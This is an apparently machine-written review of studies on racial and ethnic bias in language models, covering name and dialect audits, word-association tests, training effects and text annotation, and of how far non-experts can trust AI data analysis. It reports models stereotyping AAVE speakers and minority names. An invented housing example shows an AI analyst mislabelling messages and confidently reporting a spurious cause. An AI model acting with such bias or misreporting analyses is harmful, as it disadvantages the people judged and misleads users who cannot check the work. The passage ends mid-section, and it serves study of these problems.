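# Racial and ethnic bias in large language models, and how far non-experts can rely on AI-assisted data analysis

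## What racial bias in a language model means and how AI-assisted analysis works

A language model is a computer system that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps with little supervision. Employers use these systems to screen job applications, researchers use them to label thousands of documents, and people with no training in statistics ask them to explain spreadsheets. Researchers disagree about whether current models treat racial and ethnic groups differently, and in whose favour. They also disagree about whether a non-expert, meaning someone who could neither do nor check an analysis unaided, can safely leave it to a model. The two questions are connected because a model's racial bias can enter a dataset and lead to findings that a non-expert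 cannot check.

### How training shapes what a model writes about groups

Developers train a model in two broad stages. During pre-training, the model processes a vast amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts the next word well. It learns associations between words this way, including some that link groups to traits. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed this process through more than 780 saved versions of models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a single trait, such as one calling the people of Italy lazy and one calling them diligent, and recorded which sentence each version rated as more probable. In a model with one billion parameters, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose fastest during the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was also learning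 the basics of language. The preference was stronger where the stereotyped words appeared together more often in the training text. This is a correlation, but it held in both model families they checked.

Post-training then teaches the model how to behave with users, including how to handle race, and developers decide what behaviour to aim for. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a public statement of intended behaviour that the company also trains its models to follow. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists upholding fairness and avoiding hateful content about protected groups among the Spec's rules.

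Researchers have not settled how deeply post-training changes a model's biases. Yahia and colleagues found that it changed stereotyped preferences only modestly and left the internal patterns behind them largely intact. The preference for race fell slightly in all three model families they compared. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2025 OpenAI paper based on real conversations, found that post-training significantly reduced harmful stereotypes in the responses of the company's models. Both results can be right, because a model may retain an association that seldom shows in its answers. Yahia and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to ready-made sentences, while OpenAI measured what its models wrote to users.

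Post-training can have mixed effects on gender bias. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* that successive steps of post-training raised the odds that a model would identify a worker as a woman to between 2.3 and 3.1 times those of the base model. However, the base model's associations between certain jobs and women persisted.

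### Bias, stereotypes and norms

Most auditors consider a model racially biased if its output changes when only the person's racial group changes in the input. For example, a model is biased if it approves a loan for Greg Baker but refuses one to Jamal Jones on an otherwise identical application, or the reverse. The size of the bias, called the gap, is the difference between the rates or scores that the model gives two groups.

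Stereotyped output gives a person traits commonly attributed to their group, without evidence about that person. If a user asks for a story about a Mexican American student and the model makes the father a gardener when nothing in the request suggests it, the output is a stereotype regardless of what the model would write about other students. Normative output treats one group's language, views or circumstances as the standard case. For example, a model might describe "a typical wedding" as having a white dress and a church, and give every user that same description, so an audit comparing its responses across groups would find no gap.

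A gap between groups can also be justified. Sickle-cell disease is far more common in people of West African ancestry than in those of northern European ancestry, so a doctor has good reason to consider it sooner in a child whose family comes from Ghana, but not to offer that child less pain relief.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) complain that tests of language models mostly ignore such cases. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 32 are based on the idea that a fair model ignores group membership. Their own benchmark includes questions where American law treats groups differently. For example, an employer who bans headwear may refuse a baseball cap but must make reasonable accommodation for a hijab. The answers to such questions can be looked up, but the answers to others depend on values. *Do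 LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) contrasts two questions about whether to raise the share of Black or White Americans in an occupation. For sewing machine operators, the expected answer is that neither group needs an effort, while for postsecondary teachers, the expected answer recognizes a real disparity. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject the second answer even if they accepted the employment figures. Wang and colleagues accept that people can contest value-based tests on such grounds, and they ask test designers to state their values openly.

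### The audit and its origin in human hiring

An audit gives a model inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership and compares the outputs. Economists developed the method to study human employers. Survey data on Black and White workers with similar qualifications are weak evidence of discrimination, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. Some researchers instead sent trained actors to job interviews, but no two actors are identical, and knowing the purpose of the study may affect how they behave. Fictitious applications avoid both problems. British researchers began using them around 1970, and Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) later used them in Boston and Chicago for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*

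The researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements with 4,870 résumés, and randomly assigned each résumé a name such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. Random assignment made education and experience the same on average in both groups, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked people in Chicago which race each one suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people do not hear them as Black names, even though they are distinctively Black by frequency. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a gap of 3.20 percentage points, the unit for a difference between two percentages. The same result sounds much larger as a ratio, with White names getting 50% more callbacks.

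In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the exercise with 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely among companies, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

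Researchers now use this experiment as a human benchmark for language models, but they don't always cite the same gap. The headline estimate of Kline and colleagues is 2.1 points. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) give the gap as 1.6 points, which they describe as the figure after adjustment for employer and occupation.

To audit a model, researchers keep the applications and replace the employer. Gao and colleagues gave each of fourteen models a real job posting and a candidate profile, and asked for one word, yes or no, on whether to call the candidate. They then put the same profile to the model under another name, and did this for 24,024 pairs per model. Their measure is simple:

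gap = (% "yes" for White names) − (% "yes" for Black names)

A positive gap means the model favours White names, and a negative gap means it favours Black names. Audits of models have so far produced conflicting results, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) traces much of the conflict to how auditors build the test.

One part of that design is the cue, the sign of group membership in the input. Auditors use four main kinds:

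- A name: Jamal Jones in place of Greg Baker.
- A dialect: "he be working late" in place of "he usually works late". The first sentence is in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans speak.
- A stated race: "a 45-year-old Black man with chest pain".
- Earlier conversation: a detail that the user gave in a previous chat and that the assistant has stored.

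*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* tested the effect of stored information by replaying real chats with different user names in ChatGPT's memory. The person at risk there is the user, whereas in a hiring audit it is someone an institution is judging. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* distinguishes these as first-person and third-person fairness.

Any cue to race also conveys other information. Names, for example, also suggest social class. An employer or a model may also not register the name at all. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested for a class effect by comparing callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship. Vohra and Ravikiran, who also used names, caution that their results may not apply when race is signalled by dialect, explicit statements or photographs.

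### Telling a gap from luck

Some difference between groups will appear by chance even if names have no effect. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and by convention researchers call a result significant if that figure is below 5%. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, employers treated the two groups alike for 1,166 of 1,323 advertisements, mostly by calling nobody. For the other 157, employers favoured White applicants in 111 cases and Black applicants in 46. If names had no effect, those 157 should divide roughly in half, and chance would produce a split this uneven far less than once in ten thousand attempts.

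The 5% standard suits a single test. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across tasks, groups and question formats, so we should expect one or two to look significant even if no gap exists. A correction for multiple tests sets a stricter standard. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues had fourteen models, so they needed a probability below about 0.36%. Two gaps with probabilities of 4.1% and 1.9% had passed the ordinary test but no longer counted as significant. Other corrections limit the share of false alarms among the results that pass. Kline and colleagues used one to identify 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, and expected at least 22 of those identifications to be correct.

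A gap that misses the threshold may still exist. The test may have been too small to detect it.

### One analysis, from spreadsheet to answer

An AI analyst is a language model that writes and runs analysis code on a dataset and reports the result. Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, watched 15 people work with an early AI analyst, ChatGPT connected to a tool that could run code. The user uploads a file and describes the task in ordinary language. The model writes code, the tool runs it, and the model interprets the output, then continues or prompts the user for more information. It also makes assumptions that the user may never see. Although the participants analysed data regularly, they found the answers hard to check.

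Suppose a manager in a city housing office uploads a spreadsheet of 2,000 repair requests, half from Black tenants and half from White tenants. Each row lists the tenant's race, building and message, the cost of past repairs, and the number of days until someone came. The manager asks whether Black tenants wait longer, and why.

The model begins by inspecting the columns, and an ordinary error can occur at this step. *Democratizing statistics* (Enríquez, Levine and Nguyen, 2025) mentions datasets that use 9999 to mark a missing value. If the code reads 9999 as a count of days, a repair with no recorded date is treated as a 27-year wait, and a few of those will greatly inflate the average.

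To address the "why", the model labels each message as calm or angry so that the labels can be counted. This is text annotation, and it can introduce racial bias. If the model is more likely to label a message as angry because it is written in AAVE, the new column partly measures how the model responds to dialect, even though the heading makes it look like a fact about tenants.

Next the model chooses its variables and decides how to code them. It might fold small ethnic groups into "other", which hides how they fare. It might use the cost of past repairs to measure how badly a flat needs work. Enríquez and colleagues recall a similar choice in American health care, where using spending on patients to measure medical need misrepresented the health risks of Black patients. Spending understates a group's needs when the group receives less money for the same needs.

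The next choice is the statistical method. The model could compare two averages, or fit a regression, which estimates the difference between groups among requests that are alike in other respects. Deciding which respects to include requires judgement. For instance, a comparison within buildings removes any delay that arises because more Black tenants live in buildings that the city serves slowly. A specification is one complete set of these choices, from the data to the adjustments, and the manager may see the result of only one. The model can also easily make ordinary errors at this step, such as fitting a straight line to a curved relationship or running thirty tests without correcting for the number of tests.

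The model writes the code, runs it, and rewrites it if it fails. Code that runs can still be wrong, for example by counting a household twice after joining two lists.

Finally, the model explains the result in prose. Enríquez and colleagues warn that new users will mistake a correlation for a cause, or a statistically significant difference for one large enough to matter. Even if every number is right, the model can introduce racial bias at this stage by using a stereotype to fill in a missing cause.

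In an invented example, Black tenants wait 12 days on average and White tenants 10, and tone has no effect on the wait. A fifth of the messages in each group are angry. The model labels all of those correctly, but it also mislabels another fifth of the Black tenants' messages as angry. In its tables, Black tenants appear to write angry messages twice as often as White tenants. The average wait is also about half a day longer for messages labelled angry than for those labelled calm, because more of the messages labelled angry come from Black tenants. The model can then report, in fluent prose, that tone helps to explain the delay. Comparing angry and calm messages within each group would show that tone makes no difference to the wait, but it would not correct the false count of angry messages.

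## The case that models still hold racial stereotypes

The angry labels in the housing example are invented, but many researchers argue that real models make that kind of error. They accept that a current assistant, asked outright what Black people are like, will usually write something favourable or decline, because post-training taught it to. On their view, however, post-training changed only the answers that developers thought to check. The model still has the associations between groups and traits that it learned in pre-training, and these affect its output when the input only hints at race, through a name, a dialect or a way of writing. If they are right, an audit that states people's race will find little bias, even in a model that puts people at a disadvantage when their race is only implied.

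### From names to dialect

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) signalled race through names because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a question stated someone's race. They asked for advice in 14 situations that called for a number, such as what to offer for a used bicycle, how likely someone is to win a chess match or an election, and what starting salary to propose to a lawyer. They wrote each request in three versions with different amounts of detail, making 42 templates. They ran each template 100 times with each of 40 names, collecting 168,000 answers. In most situations the answers favoured the names of White men, and the names of Black women fared worst. Five other models showed similar patterns.

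Adding a verbal description of the person or the item sometimes narrowed the gap and sometimes widened it. Adding a relevant number, such as the market value of the car or the candidate's previous salary, removed it in most situations. The name seems to have affected the model's answers mainly when there was little other information to base them on.

A name is still a fairly obvious cue, and developers know that auditors use it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, relied on dialect alone. They adapted the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and describe the speakers. A model received a tweet in AAVE ("they be feelin too real") or its equivalent in standard American English ("they feel too real"), inside a sentence such as "a person who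 says this tends to be". The researchers then recorded how probable the model made various adjectives as the next word. In simplified form, the score for an adjective is:

association with AAVE = average of log (probability after AAVE text ÷ probability after standard text)

A positive score means that the adjective was more likely after AAVE than after standard English. The main comparison used 2,019 AAVE tweets and their standard English translations, so the content stayed the same. A second comparison used unmatched tweets, whose topics varied with dialect as they do in real life, and the results were broadly consistent.

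The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of surveys beginning in 1933 that asked students to pick the traits they considered typical of ethnic groups. In three older model families, the five adjectives most strongly linked to AAVE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five that students chose for Black Americans in 1933. When the researchers asked openly about Black Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only favourable adjectives, such as "brilliant", but both linked AAVE with only unfavourable ones.

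Hofmann and colleagues then tested the models' decisions, first by having them match speakers to 84 occupations. Psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest links to AAVE, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest. An occupation's link to AAVE accounted for about a fifth of the variation in its prestige. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of AAVE speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAVE speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. These results show that dialect alone can push a model's decisions in a consistent direction, but they don't predict real verdicts, because no court works like this.

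Larger models processed AAVE better than smaller ones and showed less open prejudice but more covert prejudice. Training on human feedback, a form of post-training in which people rate a model's answers, also failed to reduce covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which lacked such training, with GPT-3.5, which had it. When the models were asked directly about Black Americans, the favourability of their adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For AAVE speakers it moved from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference well within chance. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024) that alignment methods "just mask the problem". The data on human feedback support that wording better than the stronger claim that models became more covertly racist as they became less openly so, because the covert associations barely changed.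 The comparison also covered only two models.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models (Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model) on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When they saw one tweet at a time, they gave the standard version higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones, though most of the differences were small to moderate. When they saw both versions together, the differences grew, and DeepSeek's grew by about half on average. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is also asking it to compare them side by side.

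Kondapally and colleagues also found that when the tweets appeared together, labelling them as AAVE or standard English increased the differences in two of the three models. This is some evidence against the idea that post-training has dealt with all overt bias, although the name of a dialect is a less direct cue than the name of a race.

### Word associations and the colour black

Psychologists have a well-known test for attitudes that people do not admit to. In the Implicit Association Test, participants sort words as fast as they can, and most are quicker when the pairings fit a stereotype. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, wrote a version for chatbots. The model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group labels after each. With eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, the score is:

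bias = (share of the "white" labels that fall on pleasant words) + (share of the "black" labels that fall on unpleasant words) − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that the model assigned every word in line with the stereotype. GPT-4 scored 1 in one typical response, although it had appeared almost unbiased on standard benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, it chose "not enough info" for 98% of the questions that could only be answered by relying on a stereotype.

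Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias in 19, all except those involving Asian names and Hispanic names. They also asked models to write short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the White candidate for the executive post. Models declined only about 20% of such requests.

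How much this shows depends on what the test measures, which psychologists dispute even for people, as *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A person's quick associations may reflect private prejudice or only the patterns of the surrounding culture. The second interpretation fits a language model better, because it learns from patterns in text. The test words are also a problem, because the strongest racial scores in the study by Bai and colleagues came from "black" and "white". Both words also name colours, and English has many negative uses of "black" that have nothing to do with people. When African names replaced the colour words, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

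Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, examined this ambiguity in Llama 3, an open model that Meta released both with and without post-training. Post-training reduced the model's agreement with explicit statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or unpleasantness from 49.6% to 8.1%. On a word-association test, where an unbiased model would score 50%, it raised the share of stereotyped pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%. This increase apparently came from the model sorting colours, rather than from prejudice that post-training had hidden or deepened. When the researchers replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score fell to 38.5%, below the unbiased level. When they told the model that the words were colours, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as the original result.

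Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial, as a reader might well do with "black: guilty" in a model's output. But the 91.4% figure is weak evidence of how the model treats Black people, and the results for names and dialect deserve more weight.

### Why the associations are hard to remove

Sun and colleagues then copied the model's internal activity at the word "black" or "white" during the association task into a new prompt, which asked whether a word referred to race or colour, and observed how the answer changed. In the smaller Llama 3 with post-training, the copied activity pushed the answer towards colour. In the version without post-training, it did not push the answer far towards either meaning. Activity copied from names pushed the post-trained model's answer strongly towards race, so that model could represent race when the context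 was clear.

The researchers suggest that post-training taught the model to avoid stereotypes only when it recognizes that the subject is race. To test this, they inserted internal activity from a prompt plainly about race into the model, and stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms lowered the figure to about 42%. Making the model recognize race therefore reduced its bias on this test, the opposite of what would be expected if ignoring race reduced bias. However, some of the modified versions failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time.

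A second difficulty is that models do not store race in a single place. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) searched three open models for the neurons, or internal units, most closely tied to racial groups, and identified the words each neuron makes the model more likely to produce. Words for race were mixed with words for places, languages and surnames. One neuron for Asian identity promoted the names of Chinese places, and another promoted Chinese surnames. In all three models, neurons for Native Americans promoted words associated with colonialism. When the researchers reversed the effect of selected neurons, some biased predictions changed but much of the bias remained. This fits the earlier finding by Yahia and colleagues that post-training left the internal patterns behind stereotypes largely in place. The mix of words also suggests why deleting neurons is risky,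 since it could remove ordinary knowledge about the world along with the stereotypes.

Retraining on the desired behaviour has had mixed results. Hofmann and colleagues note that common datasets for human feedback contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. Kondapally and colleagues supplied some by training Llama to give each AAVE tweet the scores it had given the standard version. This narrowed the score differences on traits such as laziness and incoherence but widened them on others, including aggression and intelligence. The benefits were less reliable when the model compared two tweets directly. Another possible remedy is extra reasoning before the answer, which many recent models do by default. The title of the 2026 paper on inference-time reasoning indicates that this reduces these biases only selectively.

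### Whole conversations as a cue

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested models with real conversations, which are much closer to how people use an assistant than tweets in a fill-in sentence. The 8,011 conversations came from a public collection and involved 1,396 people who had also given their ethnicity, age and gender. After each conversation, the researchers asked two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, the same new question, such as whether the user has a certain legal right or what starting salary to expect for a described job. Because the question stayed the same, any consistent difference between groups had to come from the earlier conversation.

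Both models often changed their answers. In some areas, answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users, when chance alone would produce such differences in about 5%. The share may be lower for ordinary questions, because for medical and legal topics the researchers kept the questions on which each model was least certain.

The direction of the changes supports the stereotype argument less strongly. Users from minority groups got lower salary recommendations than White users, but the largest average difference in the salary test was just over $400. Qwen3 gave legally favourable answers to Black users more often than to White users. On factual questions with a political side, both models gave more conservative answers to Black users, and more liberal answers to Hispanic users, than to White users. Kearney and colleagues also did not separate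 style from content. Some users may have mentioned their background, and many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. The experiment therefore shows that models respond to who seems to be writing, but it does not show whether the cue is dialect, opinions or a stated identity.

### Nineteen models labelling text

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, on 19 models from nine developers in the United States, Europe and China. The models made more than four million judgments between January and March 2026, so the results do not cover models released since. The task was text annotation, the same step that went wrong in the housing example.

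For the first experiment, Törnberg wrote 211 short introductions in which someone gives a first name and adds two bland remarks, such as "Routine suits me fine." Each model was given pairs of introductions that differed only in the name, one White and the other Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arab. It then answered yes-or-no questions about 39 traits, from intelligence to laziness, with "yes" meaning more likely than not. Törnberg had removed any wording that bore on the traits, so the models had almost nothing but the name to base their answers on.

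The table gives the clearest average gaps across the 19 models, in percentage points. Each gap is the "yes" rate for the minority names minus the rate for White names. The last column shows how many of the 741 results for each group remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Names | More often rated as | Less often rated as | Significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | hireable (+3.1), gossipy (+1.9), sociable (+1.7), aggressive (+1.2) | self-disciplined (−6.0), warm (−2.3), an educated speaker (−2.0), ambitious (−1.9) | 30 |
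| Hispanic | intelligent (+3.6), analytical (+3.5), assertive (+3.1), poor (+2.2) | self-disciplined (−2.8), a good communicator (−2.8), having a science or engineering background (−2.7) | 18 |
| Asian | intelligent (+4.3), hireable (+3.0), creative (+2.6) | sociable (−4.0), confident (−3.6), a leader (−3.2), self-disciplined (−3.1) | 31 |
| Arab | hireable (+7.6), intelligent (+3.8), ambitious (+2.4), emotional (+1.9) | compliant (−3.0), self-disciplined (−2.6), a good communicator (−2.4), warm (−2.4) | 37 |

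Törnberg compares the Asian profile to the "bamboo ceiling", the pattern in which employers credit Asian Americans with ability but pass them over for leadership. All 19 models, however, rated Black and Arab names as more hireable than White ones, which agrees with several résumé audits that find models favouring minority applicants. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected only the judgment that auditors check most often. This is plausible, but the experiment did not compare the models with versions from before post-training.

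In the second experiment, the cue was dialect. Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in standard English, then produced an AAVE version of each with the same content. The models judged the introductions on 14 traits and the messages on anger and toxicity. The gaps, AAVE minus standard, are of a different order from those for names:

- Professional tone: −77.4 points
- Educated speaker: −68.8 points
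- Hireable: −30.5 points
- Intelligent: −17.9 points
- Angry: +15.3 points
- Toxic: +9.1 points

The gap ran in the same direction in all 19 models for professional tone, educated speaker, hireability and anger, and in 18 for toxicity. For professional tone and educated speaker, it was significant in every model. A Black name raised hireability by about 3 points, and AAVE lowered it by about 30.

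### How far the name effects go

Most of the name effects are small. A gap of 1.2 percentage points means that changing the names from White to Black in 1,000 otherwise identical introductions would add twelve "aggressive" labels. Few of the gaps are statistically significant in any one model. Törnberg ran 2,964 tests, one for each combination of model, trait and group, and 116 found a significant gap. For Black names and aggression, the gap was significant in one of 19 models.

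The argument therefore relies on agreement between models. For aggression, 18 of the 19 leaned the same way. If each model were an independent coin toss, agreement that strong would occur about once in 13,000 tries. But the models are not independent, because eight come from OpenAI, including three sizes each of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and developers draw on much of the same public text. If each of the nine developers counted only once, even unanimous agreement would occur by chance once in 256 comparisons, and the study contains 156, one for each trait and group. A single case of 18 out of 19 is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. However, at least 25 of the 156 comparisons have 17 or more models on the same side, and chance is a poor explanation for so many.

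Shared test materials are a better explanation for the models' agreement. All the models were given the same names, and a name conveys more than race. Törnberg used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns words into numbers so that related meanings lie close together, to select the names closest to phrases such as "Black American community". Bertrand and Mullainathan had instead asked people which race each name suggested. Törnberg's list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest an older woman as well as a Black one. The Arab list includes Arlene, Alain and Rajesh. If the models responded to age or foreignness, they would agree with one another without sharing a view of race.

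The profiles also match known stereotypes less neatly than Törnberg's summary implies. The models rated Arab names as less angry than White names, Hispanic names as more intelligent, and East Asian names as less self-disciplined, all contrary to common American stereotypes. With 39 traits, some will fit a stereotype by chance. Missing answers add some doubt, because three models gave no usable answer to between 18% and 30% of the name questions. Törnberg attributes this in one place to safety filters on negative traits and in another to trouble with the required format.

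Other recent evidence suggests that the racial associations of a first name have only a weak effect, at least on small models. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had five small models choose which of two names better fitted a sentence, such as one about a 45th birthday. The order of the names had the largest effect, followed by gender, age and popularity, and race had the smallest. Three models leaned towards names more common among White Americans, and two leaned very slightly away from them.

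### What the dialect gaps measure

The dialect gaps are too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the sample of texts is tiny. Fifty rounds of questions show clearly how a model responds to these 35 pairs of texts, but not how it would respond to others. Two design choices may also have enlarged the gaps. Törnberg added nine features of AAVE grammar wherever they could go, which may make the texts denser in dialect than everyday writing, and Hofmann and colleagues found that denser dialect produced stronger stereotypes. The models also received the texts in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects, which resembles the side-by-side setting that Kondapally and colleagues found to increase bias. However, Hofmann and colleagues started with real AAVE tweets and compared them with standard English translations, and their models also favoured standard English, so artificial AAVE can't explain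 their result.

When a model labels a text in AAVE as not professional, the label may be an accurate description of what many American employers think. Törnberg objects, correctly, that nothing in the grammar of AAVE warrants a lower rating. But "professional" describes what people in offices accept, and an annotator can report a convention without endorsing it.

Törnberg's data help separate the two readings. AAVE reduced "educated speaker" by 68.8 points but "attended university" by only 6.1. If the models had concluded that the writers lacked education, the second figure should have been much larger. Most of the biggest gaps seem to concern how the text sounds, and the models drew far weaker conclusions about the person.

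However, the models did draw conclusions about the writers. A gap of 17.9 points in intelligence is a judgment about the person, and conventions about tone don't make someone more likely to have been in prison. Llama 4 Maverick, the most extreme of the 19 models, applied the prison label to none of the standard introductions and 22% of the AAVE ones. For drug use, its rate rose from 0.4% to 26.9%. Convention doesn't excuse the gap in hireability either, because if employers habitually reject people who write in AAVE, a model that does the same is repeating the behavior that hiring audits are meant to detect.

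### Other groups and countries

Nearly all of this evidence uses American cues, and Törnberg warns that other countries may show different patterns. The study by Kearney and colleagues is a partial exception because most of the Black people in its data came from Africa. Its results for Black users are therefore weak evidence about Black Americans.

The closest parallel to the AAVE research is *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025), which paired sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, with standard German versions. Every model tested linked the dialects with negative adjectives and showed the same bias in its decisions. Describing someone as a dialect speaker increased the bias more than using text in the dialect did, and labels had a similar effect in some of the tests by Kondapally and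 colleagues.

Bavarians are not a racial minority in Germany, so models may penalize AAVE partly because it is non-standard language. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues also ran their experiment on Appalachian English, which many White Americans speak, and on text with random errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against departures from standard English could adequately explain their results. Models may well penalize many dialects, and penalize AAVE more than most, but neither study measured AAVE and the German dialects on the same scale.

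## The case that models treat one group's ways as normal

Some bias is a judgment about a person, such as rating an AAVE speaker as unprofessional. A model can also treat one group's ways as normal without judging anyone, and an audit that only compares responses to different users can miss this. Researchers therefore examine the text itself, including words that models use only for some groups and habits that models suggest to people who haven't mentioned their own.

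### Why likely text is often majority text

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that pre-training by itself narrows output, because it favours the likelier answer over a range of acceptable ones. That goes too far, because a model does best in pre-training when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 70% of the weddings in the training text had a white dress, a perfectly trained model would put a white dress in 70% of the weddings it wrote. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this reading. It found that further training on example texts has no built-in tendency to narrow output, and that some models end up more varied than the texts they should match.

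Training data and post-training also favor the majority. Training text is a poor sample of the world, and *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) treats gaps in it as the first cause of lost variety. Post-training adds to the problem because people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer the one it was already more likely to give, even when both are equally correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias. Collecting more ratings does not remove it, because the raters do have that preference. Suppose a model puts a white dress in 70% of the weddings it describes. If typicality bias squares the odds, they go from 70 to 30 to 49 to 9, and the dress appears in 84% of weddings. If it cubes the odds, the figure is 93%.

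*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on variety in model output, reports that models disproportionately default to majority populations when a request doesn't specify race or culture. *Language models generate widespread intersectional biases* examined 500,000 responses to prompts that named no identity, from five models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. The models were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to leave out minority characters or put them in subordinate roles.

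Lack of knowledge about other cultures explains little of this. In *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), 108 people from 71 Indian regions checked 540 stories that models had written about their cultures, and found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of them. That is a low threshold, since a single error was enough for a story to count. However, the models usually gave the relevant facts correctly when asked directly, but failed to use them when writing the stories.

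### Words that set a group apart

Linguists call a form marked when it carries something extra, as English plurals carry an "-s". The idea extends to people, because American writers often mention that someone is Black and leave it unsaid that someone is White. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, looked for this pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself" and collected 2,700 descriptions, covering five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They then scored each word. In simplified form:

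score = log (odds of the word in Asian descriptions ÷ odds of the word in White descriptions) ÷ standard error

A score above 1.96 meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Because the test covers the whole vocabulary, some words would pass by chance, but two other methods picked out many of the same top words.

The words that distinguished descriptions of White people were mostly about colouring, such as "blonde", "hazel" and "freckles". The words for other groups were more often about belonging to the group. "Culture" or "cultural" distinguished descriptions of both Middle Eastern and Latino people, and "heritage" distinguished those of Asian and Latino people. The models also used "religious" for Middle Eastern people, "passionate" and "dancing" for Latinos, "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, and "strength" and "resilience" for Black women. None of the top words is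 negative, so a filter for hostile language would miss them.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' descriptions with those from an earlier study, in which Black and White Americans described themselves and then imagined themselves as members of the other race. Using published lists of stereotypical traits, the researchers found more stereotypes in the models' descriptions than in the human ones. However, the lists are a crude measure of stereotyping. GPT-3.5 used more of the traits listed as "Black" for White people than for Black people, because it described so many White men as tall and athletic.

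A prompt that names a race and asks for a self-description also invites the writer to dwell on race. The researchers' second test partly avoids this problem, because a story about an Asian man need not be about being Asian. Even so, "martial arts" distinguished the models' stories about Asian characters. Apart from explicit descriptors, the only words that distinguished stories about White characters and men were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop".

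### Whether minority characters are more alike

People tend to see less powerful groups as more uniform than dominant ones. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested GPT-3.5 for the same tendency. They asked it for 30-word texts in 13 formats, such as a biography or a horror story, about men and women from four American groups. They collected 500 texts per prompt, 52,000 in all, and used an embedding model to score the similarity of every pair of texts from the same prompt.

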